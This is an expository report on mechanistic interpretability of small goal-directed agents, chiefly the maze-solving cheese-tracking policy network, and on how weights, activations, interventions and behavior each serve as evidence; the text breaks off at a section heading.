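# What in mechanistic studies of small goal-directed agents came from weights rather than behavior

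## Kinds of evidence about a trained agent: weights, activations, interventions and behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in a network until it performs well, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers compute. Part of this research concerns agents, which are networks that choose one action after another in a game or simulated world. Some agents behave as though they had a goal or a plan, and a few research groups have looked for one inside the network.

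The three best known of these agents navigate mazes, play Sokoban and play chess. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) reports that parts of a network that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese track where the cheese is. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) describes how a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares, stores and builds its plans. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) argues that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents moves later in the line of play.

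A claim such as "this network plans ahead" can rest on the network's trained weights, its activations while it runs, experiments that alter it, or how well it plays. One way to sort such claims is to ask what would be left of each if nobody had ever run the network.

### A policy network on a grid

An agent might move around a grid where each square is floor, wall, box or target. At each step it can go up, down, left or right. Its policy network takes an image of the grid as input and outputs a probability for each action, say 0.7 for right and 0.1 for each of the other three.

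The network computes the probabilities from the picture through a long chain of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. The multipliers are the weights, which are set in training and then stay the same for every input. The maze network has about 3.5 million weights and Leela's network has 109 million. The intermediate results are the activations, which the network computes separately for each picture. Moving a box one square changes the activations but not the weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program. In that comparison, activations are the values the program holds in memory while it runs.

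The maze and Sokoban networks are convolutional, which means their activations are arranged in grids called channels. Each channel has one value for each location, so a researcher can lay it over the game board and see where its values are high or low. About halfway through the maze network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations in all.

A kernel is the small grid of weights by which one channel influences another at nearby locations. In the recurrent core of the Sokoban network, each kernel is three by three. To compute a new channel's value at a square, the network takes an old channel's nine values in the three-by-three block centered on that square, multiplies each by the matching weight and adds the results. It does the same for every other old channel that feeds the new one, adds the sums together, and usually applies a nonlinear function, such as one that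 turns negative numbers into zero. The same kernel applies at every square. Linking 32 channels to 32 others takes 1,024 kernels, or 9,216 weights.

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares of the chessboard. Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes how much information one should take from the other, which gives 4,096 entries per head. Researchers often call these entries "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each board position. In this report, a head's weights are the fixed matrices that help produce those entries.

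### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | What has to run | What it can establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reading | Draws a conclusion from the values of the weights | Nothing | How one part of the network acts on another, for every input |
| Activation reading | Records activations on chosen inputs and looks for a pattern, by eye, by statistics or with a probe | The network, on those inputs | What information a part carries on those inputs |
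| Intervention | Changes activations or weights and observes how the output changes | The network, with and without the change | That the part affects the output on the inputs tried |
| Behavioral check | Observes only what the agent does, with its internals untouched | The agent, in its environment | What the agent does in the situations tried |
| Architectural inference | Reasons from how the network is wired, without looking at the trained values | Nothing | What the network can and cannot compute, however training went |

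Behavior is the easiest evidence to collect, but it often fits more than one explanation. During the maze agent's training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, so an agent that heads for cheese and an agent that heads for the corner would have behaved much the same. Mini and colleagues give this kind of ambiguity as their reason for studying the network's internals.

Inference from a network's architecture also takes little effort, and within its limits it is certain. A kernel three squares wide can carry information only one square in each direction per convolution, so a Sokoban network of this type cannot link a box to a distant target in a single step, whatever it has learned. But the architecture does not show what the network has learned, and a guess about that based on architecture can be badly wrong. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, printed the weights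 of small policy networks as text and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which task each had learned, without letting it run them. In one experiment, four networks had learned four different control tasks through a common interface of eight inputs and four actions, which is the native interface of one of the tasks, a game called LunarLander. The model answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually from the network's shape alone.

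Interventions cause the most confusion, because a researcher can intervene on weights as well as on activations. Editing a weight and watching what the agent then does is an intervention rather than a weight reading, because the conclusion comes from the change in behavior. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on weights when they multiplied some of the Sokoban network's kernels by a constant and found that it could solve larger levels.

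A single study can use evidence from both weights and behavior. Kundu gave Claude the printed weights of a policy that never reached the flag in MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Claude proposed edits based on its reading of the weights, and when the edited policy was run, it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Kundu also found that the edited network implements a known textbook controller, so the repair is weak evidence about what the original weights computed.

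### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations. For the grid agent, researchers could record the activations on a few thousand levels, note whether the agent later pushes a certain box to the right on each, and train a simple classifier to predict the push from the activations. If the classifier does well on new levels, the activations contain information about the push.

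Activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. The picture of the grid includes every wall, for example, so a probe on an early layer could probably recover all the walls, including those that make no difference to the agent's choice. A powerful probe might even work out the answer for itself from that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which interventions or other methods then have to confirm. To check whether the probe was working out the answer itself, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it did far worse. This shows that the trained network supplies most of the information, but not that the network uses it.

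Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the grid agent stops solving levels when a channel is set to zero, the channel mattered, but the size of the effect can be misleading. A channel that normally stays near 5 may never be zero in ordinary play, so later layers then receive values unlike any they received in training. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the known problems of methods that perturb a network. Using the average disturbs the network less, but an average can also be a value that no real level produces.

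Activation patching, which the maze researchers call resampling, replaces some activations with those from a run on another input. For example, two levels might be identical except that the target is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. The researcher runs the network on the second level and saves one channel's values, then runs it on the first level with the saved values replacing that channel's own. If the agent now heads right, that channel carries information about the target's position and the network uses it. Patching can only detect what differs between the two inputs. Both levels here have the same walls, so this experiment can't show where the network handles walls.

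### A kernel with three weights

A small example shows how far the weights go by themselves. Take a single row of five squares and a channel, A, with one value per square. A kernel of three weights links A to a channel B in the next layer. The weights apply to the left neighbor, the square itself and the right neighbor, and training has set them to 1, 0 and 0. The kernel's contribution to B at square i is then

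B(i) = 1 × A(i−1) + 0 × A(i) + 0 × A(i+1) = A(i−1).

If A holds the values 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, the kernel gives B the values 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, counting anything beyond the edge of the row as zero. This is a weight reading because the formula shows, without any sample values, that the kernel copies whatever A holds at a square to B one square further right in any level.

Suppose the row belongs to a Sokoban level. If A is high on squares from which the agent is going to push a box to the right, the kernel extends a plan, because a box that leaves square 2 arrives on square 3 and the next push starts there. If A is high on walls, the same weights mark the squares just to the right of a wall. If A follows the agent around, they mark the square beside it. The weights are 1, 0 and 0 in all three cases, so finding out which one is real requires seeing when A is active. That normally means running the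 network on several levels and comparing A with what happens in them. Researchers can then give the channel a label, which is the meaning they assign to it.

Voss and colleagues describe the same problem in image networks. They write that weights "in a vacuum" are not very interesting, and they compare the remedy to a programmer naming the variables in a compiled program while taking it apart. Taufeeque and colleagues report a real kernel much like the toy one. It copies a channel for downward box pushes into a channel for downward agent moves, one square higher up. They had named the two channels by inspecting activations.

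The problem is less severe at a network's input and output than in the layers between them. The designers fixed the meanings of the pixel colors and the actions, so a researcher can sometimes tell from the weights alone what a channel directly connected to the input image responds to, or which actions a unit directly connected to the output promotes.

Two studies from November 2026 show this with real networks. In one of Kundu's experiments, Claude had to name the Atari game that a network had learned to play. The network's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the prompt did not say what any byte meant. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly picked out the bytes with unusually large weights, and for Pong and Breakout it then matched them to public memory maps that it had apparently memorized. For Ms. Pac-Man it also found the bytes with large weights but knew no map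 that fitted them, and it failed all five times. Kundu counts finding the influential bytes as weight reading but says that "naming them is recall". Freeway, a game about crossing a road, needed less recall because the output layer favored every action that involved moving up, and the prompt listed the actions.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same AI model, Claude, on image classifiers. One had learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. The signs of the weights in its last layer separate the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs, and Claude found that split. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left the network's accuracy at about 82%. Claude found the split in its new place but still named the classes in their usual order, so it took the airplane output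 for "bird". All its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. This was a single run on a network that is not an agent. Still, the renumbering separates structure from meaning quite cleanly, and only the structure could be recovered from the weights. Ahmed also points out that in the earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, where another model named the right game for all four networks, the prompt had stated what each input channel represented.

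### Inputs tried and every possible input

Running a network provides evidence only about the inputs it was run on, though it is easy to do and the labels depend on it anyway. A channel that matches planned pushes in a thousand levels might do something else in an unusually shaped level. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a study of language models trained to read weights, argues that methods based on activations cannot detect hidden behaviors unless the researcher knows which inputs to try, because these methods need specific inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly contrast explanations that hold only for the prompt under study with weight-level analysis, which applies to all inputs. This matters in practice for agents because people mostly want to know what an agent will do in situations that nobody has tested.

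A fact about weights holds in every level, but it does not by itself determine behavior. The toy kernel shows this if we add a channel W, which is 1 on walls and 0 elsewhere and feeds into B through the kernel 0, −1, 0. In a level with a wall on the third square, B receives 0.8 from A and −1 from W at that square. The sum is −0.2, which becomes 0 after a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The copying weight is still 1, so the kernel still passes A's value one square to the right, but B is not active to the right of every square where A is active. How often a wall cancels the copied value depends on which levels come up and on the values of A and W in them.

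A large weight in a trained network may have almost no effect in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, calculated the direct connections between the word fragments a single-layer language model reads and those it predicts. The strongest connection from "IN" promotes "utions" as the next fragment. In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this connection has on the prediction makes it worse, but the effect is mostly very small because other parts of the model outweigh it. The researchers found this by running the model on about 537 million fragments of text and measuring the effects. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect barely worsened the model's predictions.

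They attribute such misleading connections to the way the model squeezes many features through a narrow shared pathway. The connections they studied are products of several weight matrices, and training never set them individually. Training does set the values of a kernel between two channels directly, so a kernel may be less prone to the problem. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections in the weights with those active on a given prompt, and it reports another example in a language model. One feature's strongest connections lead to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", fragments unrelated to what the feature does.

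Multiplying weights together across layers, a common way to see how distant parts of a network are related, can hide real connections. Voss and colleagues describe a detector in an image network that certain earlier units excite in some pictures and inhibit in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the detector appears to have no connection with those units.

Evidence read from weights is also rare. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers in the field concentrate on activations and give little attention to how the weights produce them. Voss and colleagues had already found this surprising in 2021, since neuroscientists would highly value the same information about a brain, and anyone with a copy of an artificial network already has it.

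## The maze agent and its cheese-tracking channels

The maze agent was first studied only through its behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese in randomly generated mazes. Once the networks had learned to find cheese in or near the top right corner, the researchers put it elsewhere and watched where the mouse went. The idea came from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with simpler mazes of a fixed size.

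Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Its formal definition depends only on the agent's behavior. For a path τ through the environment, p_agt(τ) is the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that pursue nothing in particular. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt(τ) is still, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a small gridworld, because doing so is impractical in larger environments. They judged the maze networks by where the mouse went. They state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network runs an optimization process of its own.

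Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. For network n, the cheese lay on a random open square among the n-by-n squares at the top right of the maze. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps and received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. Networks 1 and 2 never learned to pursue cheese far from the corner. Networks with larger training regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but the researchers found that these networks kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

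Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5. During training, the cheese could be on any open square of a five-by-five region in the top right corner of the maze, so reaching the corner itself was not enough to earn the reward. Training must therefore have made the network's output depend on where the cheese is, at least within that region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse it controls sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and in certain mazes to neither.

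The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (moving in one of four directions or doing nothing). It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current image. Its 15 convolutional layers are grouped into three blocks of five. Two fully connected layers, in which every input can affect every output, then turn the last block's channels into action probabilities. A separate output, the value head, estimates future reward. Most of the study concerns the eighth convolutional layer's 128 output channels.

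### Goals inferred from behavior

Mini and colleagues first claim that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. Their evidence for this is entirely behavioral. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to the cheese and one to the top right corner. The two paths often overlap at first, and the researchers call the square where they split the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and a mouse heading for either would take the same route.

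They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the five-by-five training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often.

To improve on that, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of reaching the cheese from measurements of the maze:

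log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and b₀ to b₃ are the fitted coefficients. On mazes not used in the fit, the formula was right 82.4% of the time. The coefficients of all three distances were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

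The researchers chose the three features from 11 candidate measurements. Six of the 11 beat the 71.4% baseline when used alone, but many of the six are strongly correlated. For example, the two distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Such correlations can give a feature a misleading regression coefficient, even one with the wrong sign. The researchers therefore repeated the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three features whose coefficients never changed sign. They rely on the signs and their stability, and warn against reading much into the coefficients' sizes.

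The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance x₃ is the most interesting of the three, because an agent that only planned an efficient route would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude from its effect that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of cheese. The evidence for this is thin, because dropping x₃ lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, and on a second batch of 10,000 mazes it did not lower accuracy at all. When the researchers ran the same regression on 13 of the networks, the coefficient of x₃ was zero or positive in four, whereas those of x₁ and x₂ were negative in all 13.

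The regression shows that the choice between cheese and corner depends on the layout of the maze. It is less clear that the agent has several goals, because a single objective could also produce this pattern. The researchers sketched one in which the agent values being near the corner at every step, assigns a fixed value to the cheese, cares less about later rewards, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that it would fit the data in detail but did not rule it out. In some mazes, the mouse settles well below the top right corner, which fits neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner".

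Mini and colleagues' preference for several goals also has a background in shard theory, which the project grew out of. The theory holds that training gives an agent several goals, each active in situations like those in which training rewarded it. It also predicts that each goal is made of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. In the comments under the March 2023 online post that first presented the work, one team member wrote that they had looked for shards and, "I think", found them. Behavior alone could not settle whether they had, and in the rest of the study they look inside the network.

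### Eleven channels picked by eye

The second claim is that some channels track the location of the cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed channel 55 while looking through the activations. Its values are around 0.6 where the cheese is and usually about −0.2 elsewhere. If the cheese moves left in the image, the patch of positive values moves left too. Grietzer and Alex Turner, who supervised the project, then looked through all 128 channels and found ten more that visibly follow the cheese.

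This is the simplest form of activation reading. Two researchers chose the 11 channels by looking at heatmaps, without a probe or numerical threshold. They may have missed channels that encode the cheese's location less visibly, and some of the channels they chose may also carry other information.

The first sign that channel 55 affects behavior came from an ablation. When Grietzer set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, with no other visible effect.

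The main test was resampling, or activation patching, which replaces the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels affect the output only by carrying the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should work as well as the originals, however different the walls are. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were in that other location.

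Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes by checking whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the network uses location information from these channels. The researchers acknowledge that the 11% is evidence that the channels also contribute something other than location.

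A second measurement gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated the action probabilities at every open square, with and without resampling, and averaged the change. As a control, they did the same with 11 channels chosen at random from the remaining 117.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
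| 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese affects the result for the cheese-tracking channels and makes almost no difference for the control channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the 11 cheese-tracking channels carried only that location, the figure of 0.88% should be close to zero. It is 70% of the figure for a random location and higher than either figure for the control channels.

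These numbers were weaker than Turner expected. The researchers suggest that they had happened to pick channels that strongly affect the output in general. In a separate comparison, resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% or 0.31%, depending on whether the cheese was in the same place. For channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06%. They also point out that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares. Most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has little to decide, so the average is bound to be small. This explains why all four numbers are small, but not why 0.88% is so close to 1.26%.

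### Steering with a single activation

If channel 55 encodes the location of the cheese, writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation instead of to the real cheese. The researchers had tried a range of values and settled on +5.5 by hand-tuning on one maze.

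The effect has limits. Some locations are much harder to steer the mouse to than others, and it sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. To measure this, the researchers defined a normalized path probability. If the shortest path to a square takes t steps, and the network gives the correct action at each step the probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on up to π_t, then

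P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. For a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its fourth root is about 0.78. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable, since otherwise every long path would look improbable.

The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each open square in turn and calculated P for it. In 13 by 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time.

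Steering worked best for squares near the path from the start to the top right corner and got harder farther from that path. The unedited mouse was also less likely to go to those distant squares, and the edit raised the path probability above that baseline at every distance. So the edit makes the mouse more likely to go to the target but doesn't remove the network's existing tendency to go up and to the right.

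Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. This is plausible, since 11 channels picked by eye are unlikely to be the full set, but the comparison does not prove it, because some of the shortfall could come from how crude the edit is. Real cheese produces a natural pattern across all 11 channels, with suitable values at the cheese and around it, while the edit produces one unusually large number per channel, on a 16-by-16 grid that does not line up exactly with the maze squares.

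### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another set of interventions changes all 32,768 activations of the layer at once. Write A(m, c, s) for these activations when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s, and let s₀ be the starting square at the bottom left. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes at the start:

V_cheese = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, no cheese, s₀).

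The researchers calculated it once for each maze. Then, at every step of the mouse's route, they replaced A(m, c, s) with

A(m, c, s) + α × V_cheese,

where α is a number they chose. With α = −1 they subtracted the vector.

At the starting square, subtracting V_cheese from A(m, c, s₀) gives exactly A(m, no cheese, s₀), so the later layers receive the same numbers as in a maze without cheese. This is not guaranteed once the mouse has moved, because the activations are different, but the intervention still worked. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general.

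Adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. This surprised the researchers, who had first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Grietzer proposed that the vector instead affects the network's perception of cheese at one particular place, so that subtracting it removes the signal that cheese is there, while adding it strengthens a signal that is already clear.

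Two further results fit this explanation. The cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position, but it usually fails if the cheese is farther away. In some mazes, the mouse behaves almost exactly the same whether the researchers subtract the vector or delete the cheese from the image. In a few mazes its behavior differs, so the explanation is approximate.

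Alex Turner later built a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a corridor leads all the way into the corner. Turner therefore compared the original maze m with a copy m′ in which such a corridor was open:

V_top-right = A(m′, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀).

The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues gives this formula with the two mazes in the opposite order and no cheese in m′, but its appendix and Turner's account use the same order as here.

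Adding this vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the top right corner, including in mazes where it would normally stop short. Subtracting it has almost no effect, and Turner commented, "I wish I knew why." Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector, which also works in only one direction, may apply here. The original maze has no corridor into the corner, so adding the vector would supply a missing signal, but there would be no signal for subtraction to remove. The published experiments do not test this explanation.

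When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner also found that a top-right vector from one maze often works in another, and that adding very large multiples of it ruins the mouse's behavior.

Intervening with either vector has clear effects, but two details limit how far the results generalize. Turner chose the layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one where the result looked interesting. Also, adding the cheese vector failed in this agent, but in network 6, which has the same architecture and a slightly larger training region, it increased cheese-seeking in the maze where Turner tried it.

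### How close the study came to the weights

None of these findings came from the values of the weights, but the online post by Mini and colleagues contains two arguments about how the network is wired and one analysis that depends indirectly on the weights.

The first argument concerns the negative values in channel 55. The next stage of the network is a residual block, which adds a correction to its input:

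output = x + F(ReLU(x)).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and F is two convolutions with another ReLU between them. A value of −0.2 in channel 55 becomes zero before it reaches the first kernel of F, so it cannot affect the correction. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any weights and every maze. But the block also passes x along unchanged, so the −0.2 reaches the third group of layers unless the correction cancels it. That group starts with a convolution, with no ReLU before it.

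The wiring thus blocks the negative values along one route but not another. Their effect along the open route, if any, depends on the trained kernels there, which the researchers did not examine. In another intervention, they replaced all of channel 55 with −0.2, except for +5.6 at the target, and the mouse went to the target much as before. Steering therefore does not require the exact pattern of negative values.

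Their second argument relies on the fact that a convolution passes information only between nearby squares. A pixel in the top left corner of the image can affect at most 25 of a channel's 256 activations at this layer, and a pixel in the middle at most 100. Values of channel 55 far from the cheese must therefore come mostly from the walls and corridors around them. If those values mattered, the researchers argue, resampling from a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place would have changed the mouse's behavior more than it did. They conclude that the negative values are probably unimportant. The limits on what a pixel can affect are certain, since they follow from the architecture, but the conclusion about the negative values also depends on the resampling results, in which different walls did have some effect.

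The indirect analysis used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output. It moves the activations step by step from a neutral starting point to their actual values, calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation at each step, and adds up the results. The sensitivities depend on the weights of all the later layers, but the method combines those weights into one number per activation, for one input at a time. According to the post, Ulisse Mini used this method to find that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently, but the post gives no figures for this. Its credits also list unreleased work by another team member on "weight reflections", without explaining the term.

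The researchers acknowledged in the post that they did not yet deeply understand what the later layers do with any of the 11 channels. They also did not know how to steer the mouse reliably with channel 42, or when its positive values have a strong effect.

That admission is hard to reconcile with the word "circuit", which Mini and colleagues use for what they identified behind the goal of reaching the cheese. A circuit usually means a set of units together with the weighted connections through which they influence one another. The study identified 11 channels and showed that changing them changes the mouse's behavior, but it did not trace the connections into or out of them. Eight convolutional layers lie between the image and the channels, and seven more convolutional layers and two fully connected ones lie between the channels and the choice of action. The next convolution alone has 128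 kernels that take channel 55 as input. "Circuit" here therefore means that some path must run from the cheese in the image through these channels to the action. The interventions support that, but they do not reveal what the network computes along the way.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, compared activations in the network's last convolutional layer on two mazes. The mazes differ in the position of one wall, so that the way to the cheese leads up in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 differed strongly between the two. In a larger set of mazes with the cheese in the training region, a high total activation in this channel almost always meant that the way to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the cases where the total was high, but this usually did not lead it to the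 cheese.

The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward. The author proposes that the last two layers respond to a high total by moving the mouse up, and that outside the training region the channel often points to the top right corner instead of the cheese.

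This would have been a good place to read weights, because only two fully connected layers separate channel 121 from the action probabilities, and the meaning of each action is already known. One could follow the weights from the channel to the units of the first layer, and from those units to "up" and the other actions. A ReLU lies between the two layers, so the channel's effect on the actions would still depend partly on which units are active. Like the original study, the follow-up relied on activations and the zeroing experiment instead.

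### Belief or motivation

The online post treats channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". One reader objected, asking why the channel should not simply be the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what ought to change when someone moves the cheese.

Grietzer answered by pointing to the number of channels. Several, including 42 and 88, encode the cheese's location, and each seems to start a computation that encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer described each channel as a perceptual gate to one of these computations.

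Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some area of the maze. If there is cheese, that area moves with it. Under this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese also changes the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that do not individually look like motivation.

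Another commenter accepted that last point but saw a practical difference. In a more intelligent agent, the same change in belief could lead to many different plans, so editing beliefs would not reliably control what the agent does. Other parts of the agent might allow such control, and the commenter would reserve the word "values" for those. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not scale in this way, and was more interested in how training produces motivations.

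This disagreement is partly about what "motivation" means. If a motivation is whatever attracts the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position, the steering experiment is enough to show that channel 55 is part of a motivation. But that definition doesn't settle the factual question of whether the network represents the cheese's location separately from the tendency to go there.

The existing evidence favors the view that channel 55 represents the cheese's location rather than a motivation to seek it. The mouse sometimes ignores the place where researchers have set the activation to +5.5, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so whether it goes there must depend at least partly on something outside this channel. The cheese vector offers less direct evidence for the same view, because it covers all 128 channels. If the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese,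 adding it should make the mouse seek cheese more, and it should work wherever the cheese is, but neither is the case.

Grietzer's argument rests mainly on channel 42. Setting one of its activations to a high value has an effect only in certain parts of the maze, whereas channel 88 behaves much like channel 55. This suggests that later layers process the channels differently, but it does not show that channel 42 itself is a motivation, since later layers could also use two records of the same location for different purposes.

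Two further experiments could help decide the question. The network's value head estimates future reward, and a belief about the cheese should affect that estimate as well as the mouse's route. Researchers could write a false cheese location into channel 55, close to the mouse, and check whether the estimate rises. The post's credits list unreleased work by Mini on how well the value head and the policy agree. Researchers could also retrain the network to avoid cheese. If channel 55 records a location, it could stay mostly unchanged while the later weights change, because an agent that avoids cheese also has to locate it. If the channel is part of an attraction to cheese, its positive values at the cheese should shrink or disappear.

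Grietzer's claim that each channel leads to a different computation is also a claim about weights, because the kernels in the next layer determine which other channels are combined with channel 42 and which with channel 55. If channel 42 is combined with channels that mark the top right of the maze, and channel 55 is not, that would explain why one of them works only in some areas. Checking this would require labels for the other channels, but Mini and colleagues had labeled only the 11 that follow the cheese.

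## Later maze agents: networks built for weight analysis, and mazes with several targets

The ReLUs between the original maze agent's layers are one obstacle to interpreting its weights, because they can make weights that matter in one maze have no effect in another. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained new agents that multiply pairs of values where an ordinary network would apply a ReLU. These layers are called bilinear, and ordinary linear algebra is enough to decompose their weights.

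### Why a bilinear layer can be read from its weights

A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and training has set the weights to 2 and 1 in the first sum and to 1 and 2 in the second. The output is

y = (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

This is a quadratic form, meaning that every term is a constant times a product of two inputs. The constants fit into a symmetric matrix Q with rows (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2), where the 5 is split equally between x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. They depend only on the weights, so the same matrix describes the layer for every input. No single matrix could describe ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) this way, because it equals the weighted sum for some inputs and zero for others.

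The eigenvectors of Q are the directions that Q stretches or flips without turning, and the eigenvalues are the stretching factors. Here Q multiplies (1, 1) by 4.5 and (1, −1) by −0.5. With both eigenvectors scaled to length one, the output becomes

y = 4.5 × ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5 × ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

No term mixes the two directions any longer, so each contributes separately. The first has an eigenvalue nine times as large as the second, so we can tell from the weights that the layer mostly responds to the sum of its inputs.

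A real layer has many outputs, each with its own matrix. A researcher can combine these into a single matrix by choosing an output direction, which is a list of how much each output should count, and adding the matrices in those proportions. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced this method on networks that classify handwritten digits, using the ten digit classes as output directions. Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like digits or parts of digits when displayed as images, and keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

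The same approach can recover a hidden rule. In a public interpretability challenge, a network labeled an image "true" if it closely resembled either a certain picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained a bilinear network on the task and decomposed its weights in the direction "true minus false". One eigenvector had by far the largest eigenvalue, and it computed the required similarity. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear. It also benefited from the known meanings of the pixels and the two answers, which a maze agent's middle layers do not offer.

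### From a cheese probe to filters in the weights

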